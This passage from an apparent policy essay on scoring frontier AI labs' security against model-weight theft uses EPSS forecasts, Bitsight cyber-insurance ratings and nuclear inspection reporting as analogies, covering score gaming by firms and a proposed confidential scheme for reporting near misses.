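The study also shows how a stand-in can fall short. EPSS is trained on exploitation of any kind, and v4 covered about 75% of that exploitation with 6% of the effort. It caught only 40% of later catalogue entries in 2025 with 5% of the effort. Part of the gap arises because Martinuz and Ceravolo looked only at recently published vulnerabilities that were not yet in the catalogue.

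An analyst who scores labs should copy their use of dated scores, saving each forecast with its date and never overwriting it. One vulnerability had an EPSS score of 3.5% a week after publication and 63.8% by day 30, and entered the catalogue months later. A tester who looked up only the later score would give EPSS too much credit for its first forecast.

### Better scores without better security

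Once a score affects a firm's costs, the firm has a reason to improve the score itself. Marsh McLennan advised firms to fix the problems that Bitsight's most predictive signals detect and to show the results to insurers when negotiating cover. It also said that insurers that use Bitsight's data underwrite more than half of the world's cyber-insurance premiums.

Much of that fixing will be real. But a firm could also move old machines to internet addresses that the rating company doesn't link to the firm, or clean up only what a scan can detect. Suppose that half of the 200 slow patchers in the example of 1,000 firms hide their slow patching and change nothing else. The measured relative risk falls from 4 to 3, and the 100 firms that hid it look safe but still have a 5% risk.

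Honest compliance can also improve a score without improving security. The Atlantic Council describes US government guidance that once recommended complex passwords and frequent changes. Users responded with predictable patterns, which attackers learned to guess. A signal that measured compliance with the password rules would still have shown an improvement.

Rating companies can limit concealment. They scan firms from outside, so firms can't give false answers, and Bitsight checks some firms' address lists by hand, which makes old machines harder to hide. If more firms hide problems anyway, the signals they manipulate will correlate less with incidents, and a refit like the one Bitsight planned will reduce their weight.

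Refitting the score won't show which labs are gaming it, because there are no thefts to reveal that a lab is less secure than its score suggests. Whoever scores labs would have to check the signals directly, for example with unannounced inspections or by asking testers to confirm that a control works. Keeping a few signals secret would also make gaming harder, but then outsiders couldn't check the score.

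### What shared incident reports would add

Labs already have some duties to disclose breaches, but these produce few public records of breaches and almost none of near misses. The Atlantic Council wants existing US reporting rules to include consistent, updated measures of harm, and wants one federal body to analyse and publish the results. It warns that data from a handful of firms over a few years can mislead, because a firm with poor security may be lucky. Data on frontier labs also cover only a few firms and a few years, so they could mislead in the same way.

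Harm is a poor measure for weight theft because the damage may come years later and depends on what the thief does with the model. The Atlantic Council acknowledges that stolen information more often creates a risk of future harm. A scheme for labs would also need to collect near misses and record for each one the date, the type of attacker, how far the attacker got, what stopped them, and the lab's security signals before the attack.

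If six labs each reported five comparable near misses a year, it would take just over two years to collect the 65 or so events needed to detect a common signal that doubles the risk. The estimate would be for near misses and would have all the problems of a stand-in, but reports on how far attackers got would help test the link with theft. The labs would need shared reporting thresholds and regular checks. Otherwise, those with the best monitoring would again look the least safe.

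Confidentiality would make labs more willing to report, and it would keep details of weak defences away from attackers. The body receiving the reports could publish totals and signal weights without naming labs. The NRC similarly publishes combined results from security inspections of nuclear sites in its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*.

Such a body could also hold analysts' dated forecasts and score them against thefts that never become public. Market prices are hard to interpret because the chance of a publicly attributed theft differs from the chance of any theft, and this scoring would remove most of that gap. It would still miss thefts that the lab never noticed.
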